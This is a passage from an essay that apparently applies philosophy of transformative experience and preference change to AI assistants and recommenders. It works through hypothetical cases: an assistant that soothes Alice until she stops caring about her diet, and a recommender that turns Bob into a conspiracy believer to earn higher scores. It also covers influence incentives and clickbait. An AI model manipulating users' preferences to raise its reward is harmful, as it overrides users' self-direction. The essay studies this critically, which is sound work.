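In the cases so far, the person could at least understand what she was agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that such understanding is impossible for some of life's largest changes. Her main example is having a first child, a decision Nadia faced before her baby arrived in March.

On the standard theory of rational choice, Nadia should consider what might happen if she has a child, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

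expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

She should do the same for remaining childless and choose the option with the higher total. Rough figures will do. Paul argues that Nadia can't supply even these:

1. To choose rationally, Nadia needs at least approximate values for the outcomes.
2. She is choosing, as people usually do, largely by what each life would be like for her.
3. She can know what having a child is like only by having one.
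4. She can estimate how much she would value that experience only if she knows what it is like.
5. Therefore, she cannot rationally choose in this way, whether she decides for or against having a child.

*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* calls step 3 the Knowledge Premise and step 4 the Value Premise. Paul supports the Knowledge Premise with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Paul thinks people similarly learn what having a child is like only by having one, and that looking after other people's children is too different to teach them this.

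Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, but Nadia would still have to say how bad each outcome would be.

Having a child may also change what Nadia cares about most. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it, and *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. When an experience is both, Nadia can't foresee what her life will be like or what standards she will judge it by.

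Some critics reject the Knowledge Premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, provides some evidence of what parenthood is like. Kind argues that imagination comes in degrees, so someone with a good imagination can work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already know what parenthood is like, in which case it won't be transformative for her.

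The Value Premise looks more vulnerable. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, they argue that a new experience's resemblance to familiar ones can give people partial knowledge of it, which is often enough to judge how desirable it is likely to be. Suppose Nadia thinks parenthood has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −15, compared with 0 for her present life. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so she has a reason to go ahead.

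Paul replies that someone who relies on such figures is no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like for her, and that a decision about who to become should rest on values she herself has assigned. That may be a good reason for Nadia not to base her decision on statistics, but it doesn't make using them irrational.

Paul's conclusion about rational choice applies less directly to consent, because people can validly consent to things for poor reasons. A patient who agrees to a sensible operation because her horoscope favours it has still consented. But if Paul is even roughly right, no description of a deep change can fully inform the person about to undergo it, and a company couldn't solve this by adding more detail to its terms.

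Her own solution, in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), is that a person can choose to transform because she wants to discover who she will become, or refuse because she wants to remain who she is. She may reasonably refuse even if experts correctly predict that she would be happier. So an assistant's confident forecast that Nadia would be happier would not give it permission to change her. If she agrees to an unforeseeable change, she has to know that it is unforeseeable.

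Callard objects that a wish for discovery can't help someone choose between two unknown lives, since both would reveal something. Pettigrew proposes that the person combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Paul thinks this treats the person's future self too much like someone else.

### Change without a moment of choice

Nadia knew she was deciding whether to have a child, but an assistant can change a user over a year without ever presenting them with a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such changes to falling in love, in which no single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but decades later the couple have a life they could not have imagined when they met. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences arise gradually and cumulatively. The subtitle of Edna Ullmann-Margalit's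 *Big Decisions* lists "drifting" alongside opting and converting.

Slow change through an assistant can therefore fit Paul's description of a transformation. Her argument doesn't fit, though, because it is about how to choose, and the problem in Nadia's case is that nobody asked her to choose.

People can also understand many such changes beforehand. Alice has eaten burgers before and knows what it is like to have one without guilt. But she didn't know that her assistant had learned to soothe her whenever she worried about her health. Its developers could have found this out and told her, so they couldn't excuse their silence by saying that nobody can foresee who she will become.

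Gradual change is easier to consent to in one respect. Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching a transformative decision gradually and reversibly, for example by living together before marrying. An assistant that introduces Nadia to jazz one record at a time gives her similar chances to stop. But a couple who move in together know they are trying something out, while Nadia may not realise she has anything to decide. It is also unclear whether agreeing to each record amounts to consenting to the whole change.

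However, a change can be just as much Nadia's own without a single decision behind it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) starts from a puzzle about how people can change their own values. If Nadia's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already cared about. If they don't, it is hard to see how she could have produced the change herself. Callard answers that a person can be guided by the values she is trying to acquire. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste, but she suspects that it is worth tasting and keeps practising. Her reasons are provisional, and she understands them better as she goes. She may take years over this without making a momentous choice.

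### Keeping control of the process

Nora Ammann builds on Callard's idea. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good.

She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender supplies a stream of videos about it, then becomes obsessed within weeks.

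Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate because he directs it himself and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meeting with the cult, but its methods then undermined her control. Finley's case is mixed because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the platform had commercial reasons to keep showing the videos. Ammann presents self-direction as a starting point and accepts that it doesn't settle every case.

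This test suits slow change better than one-time consent does. Daniel can't know in advance what loving jazz will be like, but he doesn't need to as long as he can keep checking whether he wants to continue. An assistant could support this by telling Nadia that her listening has narrowed and letting her reset its suggestions.

People constantly have to form new values for situations that their existing ones don't cover. Other people's ideas help them do this, so refusing all outside influence would not make them safer. Ammann argues that a society that kept its members from pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian, because it would subject them to arbitrary power and stop them from shaping their own lives. She also extends John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, reasoning that people have often been wrong about what matters and so have reason to protect their ability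 to change their minds.

An assistant could weaken that ability without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of *value collapse*, in which a precise measure of something we value narrows what we notice. Students who aim for a high grade average may stop paying attention to curiosity or wisdom, so they never learn that the grades leave something out. Similarly, if an assistant suggests hobbies to a man based only on the values he already has, he is less likely to discover something he would value for new reasons.

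One critic replied to Ammann that people take on the values of almost every social group they join, and we rarely object. Hardly anyone directs this process as carefully as Daniel did. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, so she could say that such changes are partly self-directed, especially if the newcomer can still see old friends and leave the group. But this reply makes the test less decisive for Finley and for most users of assistants.

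Another critic argued that people's deepest values should not change, only their views about how to realise them. Some apparent changes in values are only changes in these views, as with the shopper who gives up fluoride toothpaste but still cares about her teeth. Ammann answers that we can invent a deeper, unchanging value behind any change, such as a love of pleasure behind a new love of poetry, so this explanation is too easy to be informative.

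Giving up control for a while can also be reasonable. A third critic compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop halfway. Such a change might fail Ammann's test and still be acceptable, if the person would endorse it both now and with much fuller knowledge. Omar's 24-hour delay is a small example. Ammann sees the appeal of this idea but doubts that each person has a single, fully informed self whose verdict we could consult. She accepts that her test would rule out some good changes, such as instantly making everyone peaceful at the press of a button, unless people could somehow back out.

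Control is also of little use to someone who no longer wants to use it. On any evening, Alice could tell her assistant to stop soothing her, but she no longer wants to. That alone doesn't show that anything went wrong, because Daniel doesn't want to stop loving jazz either. But when Daniel still had doubts, he knew what he was doing to himself and could have given up after the second concert. Alice also had doubts in the first weeks, but she could have stopped her assistant then only if she had known what it was doing.

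## Whether the earlier or the later self should judge

When we ask Alice at the end of the year, she says she doesn't mind what her assistant did. She enjoys her burgers and is glad that the assistant talked her out of worrying. In January, the prospect of this change would have appalled her. She couldn't have consented to the soothing in advance, because nobody told her about it. Her approval now may make up for that, but to accept that it does, we need a reason to trust her judgment in December over her judgment in January.

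### The case for the later self

December Alice has some advantages as a judge. She has lived both ways, whereas January Alice could only imagine a life without guilt. She is also the one who has to live with the result. And people often rely on later approval, for example when they leave the sofa to go for a run because they know they'll be glad they did. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who slumps on the couch with her phone and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't welcome the nudge then. Many people would side with Diana as she feels after exercising.

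Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein built a test on this idea for "nudges", which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains that a nudge passes the test, and so is legitimate, if the person would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions, with all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needed, and no biases or gaps in her reasoning. Nobody can put her in those conditions, so whoever designs the nudge has to work out what she would say.

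Pettigrew adds that we have to ask about the influence as well as the result. A woman who likes to run her own life may be glad she saved for retirement and still resent that someone steered her into it. Alice could likewise be happy with how she eats but unhappy to learn why her assistant kept reassuring her. But in the fuller version of her story, she endorses the influence too.

### Approval that the influence produced

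Paul and Sunstein found a problem with the test in 2019, and Pettigrew illustrates it with a decision about adoption. The government nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting. The new parent bonds with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, although the government pushed someone towards a life they didn't want and relied on that life to change their mind.

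Ideal conditions don't help here, because they remove errors and biases, and a parent's love is neither. Pettigrew makes the same point with a case based on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer them to any healthier child she might have had. She'll be glad she didn't wait, but that's a bad reason for conceiving now.

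Alice's approval has a similar origin. The soothing changed the standards she uses to judge her diet, and she now approves of the soothing by those new standards. If the developers cite her approval in their defence, they are relying on something their own system produced.

How strongly Alice's approval suggests that the change was good for her depends on how likely she would have been to approve if it had been bad. Suppose we start out thinking that good and bad are equally likely. If she would approve of 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, her approval raises the probability that this one was good to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. But if the soothing makes her approve of 90% of bad changes as well, the probability stays at 50%, and her approval, though sincere, is no evidence that the change was good.

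If a change in the user's preferences also shaped the standards by which the user later approves of it, that approval isn't evidence that the change was good. But this is not evidence that the change was bad, since a good music teacher also shapes the taste by which her pupil later judges the lessons.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that shrink in this way to fit what a person can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster holds that this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. The fox's change of mind works "behind his back", as Elster puts it in *Sour Grapes*. A Buddhist, by contrast, may deliberately train himself to want less.

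In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster challenges utilitarians who think a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. He asks why satisfying wants should be the standard when the process that formed them may already have settled the choice. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a utilitarian has to say that he loses nothing when we keep them from him. And if wants could adapt without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so trying to satisfy them would not help us decide what to do.

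A company faces the same difficulty if it compares two assistants by how contented their users are after a year. If people come to like whatever their assistant is good at providing, both groups may be equally contented, even if one has given up far more.

Alice fits Elster's account only in part. After a dozen failed attempts to eat well, she may have decided that it was never worth the effort, and her assistant made that conclusion more comfortable. But the fox couldn't have reached the grapes whatever he thought of them, while Alice can still order soup. Adapting to a real limit can be sensible, as when someone with ruined knees comes to prefer swimming to running, but Alice's assistant wasn't helping her adapt to a limit of that kind.

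### Present endorsement and personal history

If the process that formed a preference matters, December Alice's endorsement isn't enough to settle the question. Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, disagree about whether it does matter.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that we are persons because we can have desires about our desires. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving, one who hates it and gives in against his wishes, and another who is glad of it and would try to bring it back if it faded. Only the willing addict has made the desire his own. Frankfurt later added that how a person came to identify with a desire makes no difference. By this standard, the taste for burgers that Alice has in December is her own, because she is content to have it and to act on it.

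Alfred Mele replied in 1995 with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things, so their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work and wholeheartedly endorses her new life. Mele thinks Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values. The two women now have the same values and endorse them equally, so the difference must lie in their histories.

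John Christman proposed a test in 1991 that looks at how a desire developed. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance doesn't count if something was inhibiting her reflection, or if she was deceiving herself or reasoning very badly.

Alice would probably have resisted in the first weeks if she had noticed what the assistant was doing. By June she would not have resisted, but perhaps only because the soothing had already worked. The verdict then depends on whether soothing inhibits reflection, which is disputable because people sometimes think more clearly when they are less afraid.

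Christman doesn't require people to have chosen the causes of their values. Many of us could look closely at how our parents taught us honesty and find nothing to resist. This answers a defender of Frankfurt who objects that if a preference must be acquired in the right way to be our own, hardly any of our values are, because nobody chooses their upbringing.

The two sides are more compatible if we separate how the assistant should treat Alice tonight from how the developers should have treated her in the spring. When she orders a burger, Frankfurt's view gives the assistant a good reason to treat the wish as hers, because she is an adult who endorses it. Whether the developers wronged her depends on what their system did to produce that wish. Similarly, a man may love being a doctor and rightly insist that nobody take his career away, even though his parents lied to get him into medical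 school.

### Eight ways to choose a judge

Developers who train a system to maximise a score have to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives using small invented cases. One case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

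The table's last column gives their results for Derek. If an objective allows several equally good policies, "yes" means that at least one of them makes him a poet.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Who judges | Main weakness | Can it make Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the scores the person gives at each moment | The person at that moment | Often rewards changing people into judges who give higher scores | No |
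| Final reward | The sum of the scores for the whole period, all given at the end | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Yes |
| Initial reward | The sum of the scores for the whole period by the standards she had at the start | The person at the start | Can hold her to old standards or make her miserable | Yes |
| Natural-shifts reward | The sum of the scores by the standards she would probably have had at each moment without the system | The person she would have become | Can't aim at better standards than she would have reached alone, and may still change her | Yes |
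| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time sum, using only policies that leave her standards to develop as they would have anyway | The person at each moment | Often leaves the system with nothing to do | No |
| Myopic reward | The score for the next step only | The person now | Allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and prevents planning | Yes |
| Privileged reward | The sum of the scores by one chosen set of standards | A self or ideal judge picked by the designers | Someone has to pick, and the system may still change her | Yes, if they pick the ambitious Derek |
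| ParetoUD | No single sum: a policy must be at least as good as inaction for every possible self, with no further gain available to one self except at another's expense | Every self she could become | May permit nothing | No |

A numerical example shows why Derek's case is awkward. Suppose the assistant has five years, and if it starts encouraging him in the first, he is a poet for the other four. The ambitious Derek would give each year as a poet 10 points and every other year 0. Once he is a poet, he gives each year −10, the figure Carroll and colleagues use.

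By his initial standards, becoming a poet is worth 4 × 10 = 40 points, and doing nothing is worth 0. An assistant that serves the initial Derek will therefore push him into poetry and keep him there, and he will lose 40 points by the scores he holds while he is there.

This result matters because initial reward is less cautious than it looks. A system that takes no account of later preferences would seem to have no reason to change them, but the assistant can't give Derek the life he wants without changing his preferences, because living that life changes them. In Parfit's original example, as Pettigrew (2018) describes it in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a man has always wanted to be a poet and then changes his mind. A friend could ask that man what he wants now, but Derek won't change his mind until he has become a poet.

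Final reward has a stranger result. The best policy is to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop, so that he gives up poetry and regains his old ambition just before the evaluation. He then judges by his ambitious standards and gives the four years he hated a total of 40 points.

Carroll and colleagues regard all of this as undesirable but admit that readers may disagree. Derek said he would rather be a poet than be happy, and someone who values achievement over contentment could say that the assistant helped him.

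### Reward lock-in

Under initial reward, a system may also cause reward lock-in, as Omar's assistant did when it kept his taste in reading fixed. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while believing that his unhealthy thought patterns are right. If the chatbot learns his standards at that point and always follows them, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would have begun to question them on his own. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term "lock-in" from discussions of whether powerful AI could fix the values of whole societies.

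Another of their examples is a cooking game in which a robot and a person make onion soup together. The person cares about the score and initially enjoys only delivering the finished soups, but doing a task makes her enjoy it more. If θ is how much she prefers handling onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, each onion she handles changes it to (1 + θ)/2. She begins at 0, so one onion takes her to 0.5 and a second to 0.75. A robot that serves her initial preference has a reason to block her way to the onions, even when picking one up would help them both. Under real-time reward, the robot instead has a reason to steer her toward the onions. Each soup takes three onions but is delivered only once, so she has more to enjoy if she likes handling onions, and the robot may block the plates until she does.

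Asking people again every few months may not solve the problem. Once the chatbot has entrenched Charlie's way of thinking, he may sincerely ask for more of the same, and his new answers will then confirm his old ones.

### When every self has a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for avoiding these results. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π has this property if

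EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that a self with standards θ would expect to give, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

Influence can pass this test, as when Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Whichever career Taylor chose, the later Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would still agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

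Such agreement is rare. The trainer is not allowed to nudge Diana, because the tired Diana objects. Bob's recommender is not allowed to do anything at all, though it is good that this stops it from showing him conspiracy theories.

For Alice, the test would rule out even the help she asked for. Suppose that in January she rates an evening of encouragement to cook at 5 and an evening without the assistant at 3. A soothed Alice, who no longer worries about her health, would rate them at 1 and 3. Encouragement fails the test because the soothed Alice prefers inaction, and it fails even if she never exists, as long as the assistant could have produced her. An assistant with more power to change people therefore has to satisfy more possible objectors.

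Kanwal and Tran also criticize ParetoUD more broadly. Doing nothing always satisfies it, so they expect it to recommend inaction in many real situations, and they conclude that we can't avoid judging which changes are improvements. Carroll and colleagues largely accept this, and suggest that developers ask whether to build a system at all if it has no unambiguously good action available. This advice is much less reasonable for an AI personal trainer than for a system that recommends conspiracy content.

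### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew's proposal gives each self a say without giving any of them a veto. In the essay *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. Each self has a *local utility*, which measures how good an outcome is by that self's values. The person should choose by a *global utility*, a weighted average of the local ones:

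U = w_past · u_past + w_present · u_present + w_future · u_future

The University of Bristol's summary of the project compares this to combining the judgments of many climate scientists into one estimate of future sea level.

Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. By her present values, conservation would suit her better, because it leaves her a little more freedom. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their work, and that as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. She would then be very slightly more satisfied than she would have been in conservation.

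Suppose Aneri now rates a career in conservation 7 and one in the police 3. Working in conservation would leave her values unchanged, so she would still rate it 7, but if she joined the police, she would come to rate that career 7.5. If her present self has weight w and her future self 1 − w, the police career is worth 3w + 7.5(1 − w) = 7.5 − 4.5w, compared with 7 for conservation. With equal weights, the police career is worth 5.25, so she should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her present self has a weight below one ninth.

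A small difference in the weights changes what Alice should do. Suppose January Alice rates another year of burgers at −8 points, December Alice rates it at 5, and both rate stopping at 0. If January Alice has a weight of 0.3 and December Alice 0.7, another year of burgers is worth 0.3 × −8 + 0.7 × 5 = 1.1, so she should continue. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, it is worth −0.2, so she should stop.

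Pettigrew devotes about a third of the book to how to set the weights. Carroll and colleagues think the proposal is real progress but doubt that the weights will work. If Alice sets new weights each time she makes a decision, she may keep abandoning her own plans. They also doubt that we can separate someone's weights from her local utilities. When January Alice says that guilt-free burgers would be a disaster, she has presumably already considered how much her later self's contentment should count.

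A more serious difficulty arises when an assistant can influence which future selves exist. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. If the system influences her, her scores rise to 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced, so both selves would rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues use this case to argue against real-time reward, but it is also a problem for a weighted average. With equal weights, leaving her alone is worth 5, because she keeps her original standards, while influencing her is worth (0 + 20) / 2 = 10, so the average favors influencing her. We could avoid this by rescaling each self's scores so that its worst option counts as 0 and its best as 1, but then a mild preference would count as much as a desperate one.

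Pettigrew's theory is also about people choosing for themselves. Aneri may decide to give her future self a large say, but if a company does this on her behalf after training the system that will shape that future self, the company is in effect deciding for her. Pettigrew's test for nudges partly guards against this. According to Carroll and colleagues, it requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial by her global utility both before and after it. A horrified January Alice would therefore block the soothing unless she gave great weight to her later contentment.

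### Reflective endorsement with other limits

Kanwal and Tran return to the later self but don't let it decide alone. In their test of *reflective endorsement*, τ is everything that happened to the person and the system over a period, and θ_T is her preferences at the end. Her dissatisfaction, D, is high if by those final preferences she would rather have had some readily available alternative. A policy is acceptable only if

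D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of regret we are willing to tolerate.

On its own, the test has the circularity described earlier, because the assistant helped to form θ_T. The result also depends on when the period ends, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. Alice might regret the burgers in March and defend them in December, so a company could get a favorable result by asking late. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a stretch of time, which would make the timing harder to exploit.

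The test can also be impossible to pass. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who wants to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. An assistant will leave her with regrets whether it helps or discourages her. Priya, on the other hand, has no regrets about her holidays, but only because trains no longer occur to her as an alternative.

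Kanwal and Tran propose four other requirements, so a policy that wins approval can still fail. The system should avoid:

- increasing the conflict between a person's wants, goals and values
- shifting her preferences too far or too fast from a baseline
- making her factual beliefs less accurate
- closing off her options when it is unsure what she really wants

Alice's assistant could meet most of these conditions. It reduced her inner conflict, since she used to want both fries and good health and now worries much less about her health. If it never told her anything false, her beliefs may be as accurate as before, and she can still order soup whenever she likes. Only the limit on shifting her preferences would clearly rule out the soothing, and even that depends on the baseline and on how large a shift we allow. Kanwal and Tran leave both open and present their framework as a starting point.

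### Looking for an independent check

Approval tells us more when the person could have disapproved. We could try to make Alice's approval more informative by giving her time away from the assistant or telling her what it did. We could also ask someone the assistant hasn't influenced.

Time away from the assistant would show whether Alice's approval depends on continual reassurance. A break can change how people feel about their lives. In the experiment before the 2018 US elections, people who left Facebook also reported greater well-being, according to Kanwal and Tran. If Alice's old worries return after a month without the assistant, its reassurance was probably suppressing them. But a thoroughly changed preference may survive any break, and a good habit may lapse during one, as many people discover when they stop going to a running club. A break can also mislead, as in Derek's case, where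 his fondness for poetry returns once he stops writing it. Comparing what people say after a break with what they said at the time would help.

The developers could disclose the influence by showing Alice the soothing messages and explaining that training had favoured them because they raised her scores. This would test whether she still approves once she knows. It might not stop the influence, since warning people about biased suggestions in the writing experiments did not stop their attitudes from shifting. An objection from Alice would be strong evidence against the influence, because she is the person it has most inclined to approve. We would learn less from her approval, since she would be judging the messages by standards they helped to form.

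A judge who hasn't used the assistant doesn't have this problem. Alice as she was in January could be that judge, if she left a record of what she wanted. A group of people who resembled her in January and were randomly assigned not to use the assistant would be better. They could read an account of her year and say whether they would want the same. If most of them were appalled while most users were content, the company would have good reason to suspect that its assistant was producing the users' approval.

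Such judges have their own weakness, because they haven't had the experience they are judging. Most people who find jazz boring would see little point in the weeks Daniel spent learning to love it. Philosophers have tried to describe a judge with neither weakness. Carroll and colleagues cite one description of an "ideal observer", who knows all the facts, can picture them vividly, takes no side, stays calm and is otherwise an ordinary person. Nobody meets that description, so someone has to guess what such a judge would say.

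Outsiders may find it easier to assess the assistant's conduct than Alice's tastes. A panel could apply the standards of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want such systems to follow. It could ask whether a good assistant, told in January to help Alice eat better, would have soothed her until she no longer wanted to. The panel could answer that without judging whether she should eat burgers.

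These checks may still disagree. Alice could spend a month away, read all the messages and still approve, while the panel remains appalled. The assistant should then probably take her order, because she has kept the preference through the best tests we can give it and she is the one who will eat the dinner. But her approval applies only to her, and the developers would still have to justify using the same method on the next person who asks for help with a diet.

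## Systems that gain by changing their users

Alice's developers asked for an assistant that satisfied her, not one that changed what she wanted, but training favoured soothing because she gave higher scores when soothed. On the incentive view, this link between soothing and scores makes the case objectionable. A system changes its user, in the sense people complain about, when the change helps it do better by its own measure of success. If it gains nothing from the change, the change is only a side effect.

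On this view, we don't have to decide whether the judge should be Alice as she was before her preferences changed or as she is now. The developers chose how to score the assistant before she used it, and an outsider can examine that choice without consulting her.

### Why it pays to change Bob

A system can gain by changing its user if its actions affect her state of mind, her state of mind affects the scores she gives later, and its training counts those scores. Training rewards higher scores whether the system found her a better dinner or made her easier to please, so a system can learn to change people even if nothing in its code refers to preferences.

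Carroll and colleagues give figures for Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his ordinary state, Bob gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for a conspiracy theory. One theory is enough to make him a believer, and as a believer he gives 100 points for another theory and −100 for being left alone. The first theory therefore costs the recommender 100 points, and each later one earns it 100. Over H evenings, the totals are:

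- A theory every evening: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200
- Doing nothing: 10H

| Evenings counted | A theory every evening | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

If the recommender is trained to do well over three or more evenings, its best option is to convert Bob. It then has an influence incentive, because every optimal policy changes him. It would have no such incentive if even one optimal policy left Bob as he would have been anyway, since the developers could choose that policy without reducing performance.

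Even if the ordinary Bob put the harm at far more than 100 points, the believer's approval could still outweigh his objection, because the objection enters the total once and the approval enters it every evening afterwards. To outweigh a year of approval, the ordinary Bob would have to score the first theory below −32,750. Carroll and colleagues consider letting him strengthen his objection this way, but point out that the believing Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two would go on outbidding each other.

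### When influence must pay in the end

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, Theorem 1, for cases with a simple structure. In these cases, the person has two possible states of mind, the original θ₀ and the changed θ₁, and can't return to θ₀ after changing. There are finitely many situations, nothing happens by chance, and the system can reach a situation where a particular action causes the change.

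Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from situation s and state of mind θ, when the person scores each step as it happens. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s₁ the situation just after the change. Suppose there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is some positive number and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. The theorem says that a system maximising the total of these scores will then have an influence incentive, provided it looks far enough ahead.

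If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could, the system eventually gets a higher total score by changing her. The proof works because the system loses points only once, when it changes her. However large that loss is, an advantage of more than ε per step will add up to more after enough steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the recommender stops. If he couldn't recover, the advantage would be 100 − 10 = 90 points an evening.

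The theorem doesn't specify how far ahead is far enough, which could be three evenings or thirty years. It applies to both good and bad changes. A reading tutor that earns points when its pupil enjoys a book has an incentive to make her a keen reader. A user who started giving higher scores without enjoying anything more would also meet the condition.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

The theorem seems to suggest an easy remedy, which some researchers have recommended. Developers could train a system to consider only the next step, so that it has no incentive to accept a loss now to make the user more profitable later. This would save Bob, because the first theory loses more than it gains.

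But some kinds of influence bring the system an immediate gain. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better immediate response but disillusions her with the recommendations, so she responds less well in future. Suppose the system earns 5 points for showing a trusting reader ordinary news and 8 for showing her clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, it earns only 1 point for anything it shows her.

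A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which earns 8 points, over an honest headline, which earns 5. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns only 8 + 9 × 1 = 17 points because it loses her trust, while honest headlines earn 50. Nine honest headlines followed by one piece of clickbait would earn slightly more, 53 points. But a recommender that makes a new ten-step plan after every headline never reaches the final step, so it keeps choosing honest headlines.

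According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn forms of influence that take many steps, such as getting a user addicted. A developer who lengthens the horizon to reduce clickbait may therefore create an addiction problem, and shortening it again may bring the clickbait back.

Influencing a user may earn a system more only when training counts a moderate number of steps. In one of their cases, a system that influences someone loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the influence loses its appeal. A system that leaves her alone earns 1 point per step. Influence gives the higher total if training counts between 6 and 15 steps, and the lower total otherwise.

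It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but the length of the session also depended on its later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly releases such a system and retrains it on the results, the system should approach the policy that long-range planning would have found. This assumes accurate predictions and stable conditions, which real platforms may not have.

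### A news feed that learned to polarise

Researchers worked out much of this for recommenders before chat assistants became common. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might learn to change its users' interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, defined this behavior and tested for it in a small simulation.

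Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other recognised friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A realistic model of the feed therefore needs a variable for interests that the records don't show, which they call θᵀ. Recommendations can affect θᵀ, which affects later clicks.

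In their causal diagram, arrows run from each cause to its effects. Aₓ is a recommendation, Sₓ₊₁ is the record of clicks after it, and Rₓ is the reward for it. The diagram contains two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

- The intended path: Aₓ → Sₓ₊₁ → Rₓ. The feed shows the user something she likes, and she clicks.
- A path through the user: Aₓ → θᵀₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁. The feed changes her interests, and this affects whether she clicks on the next item.

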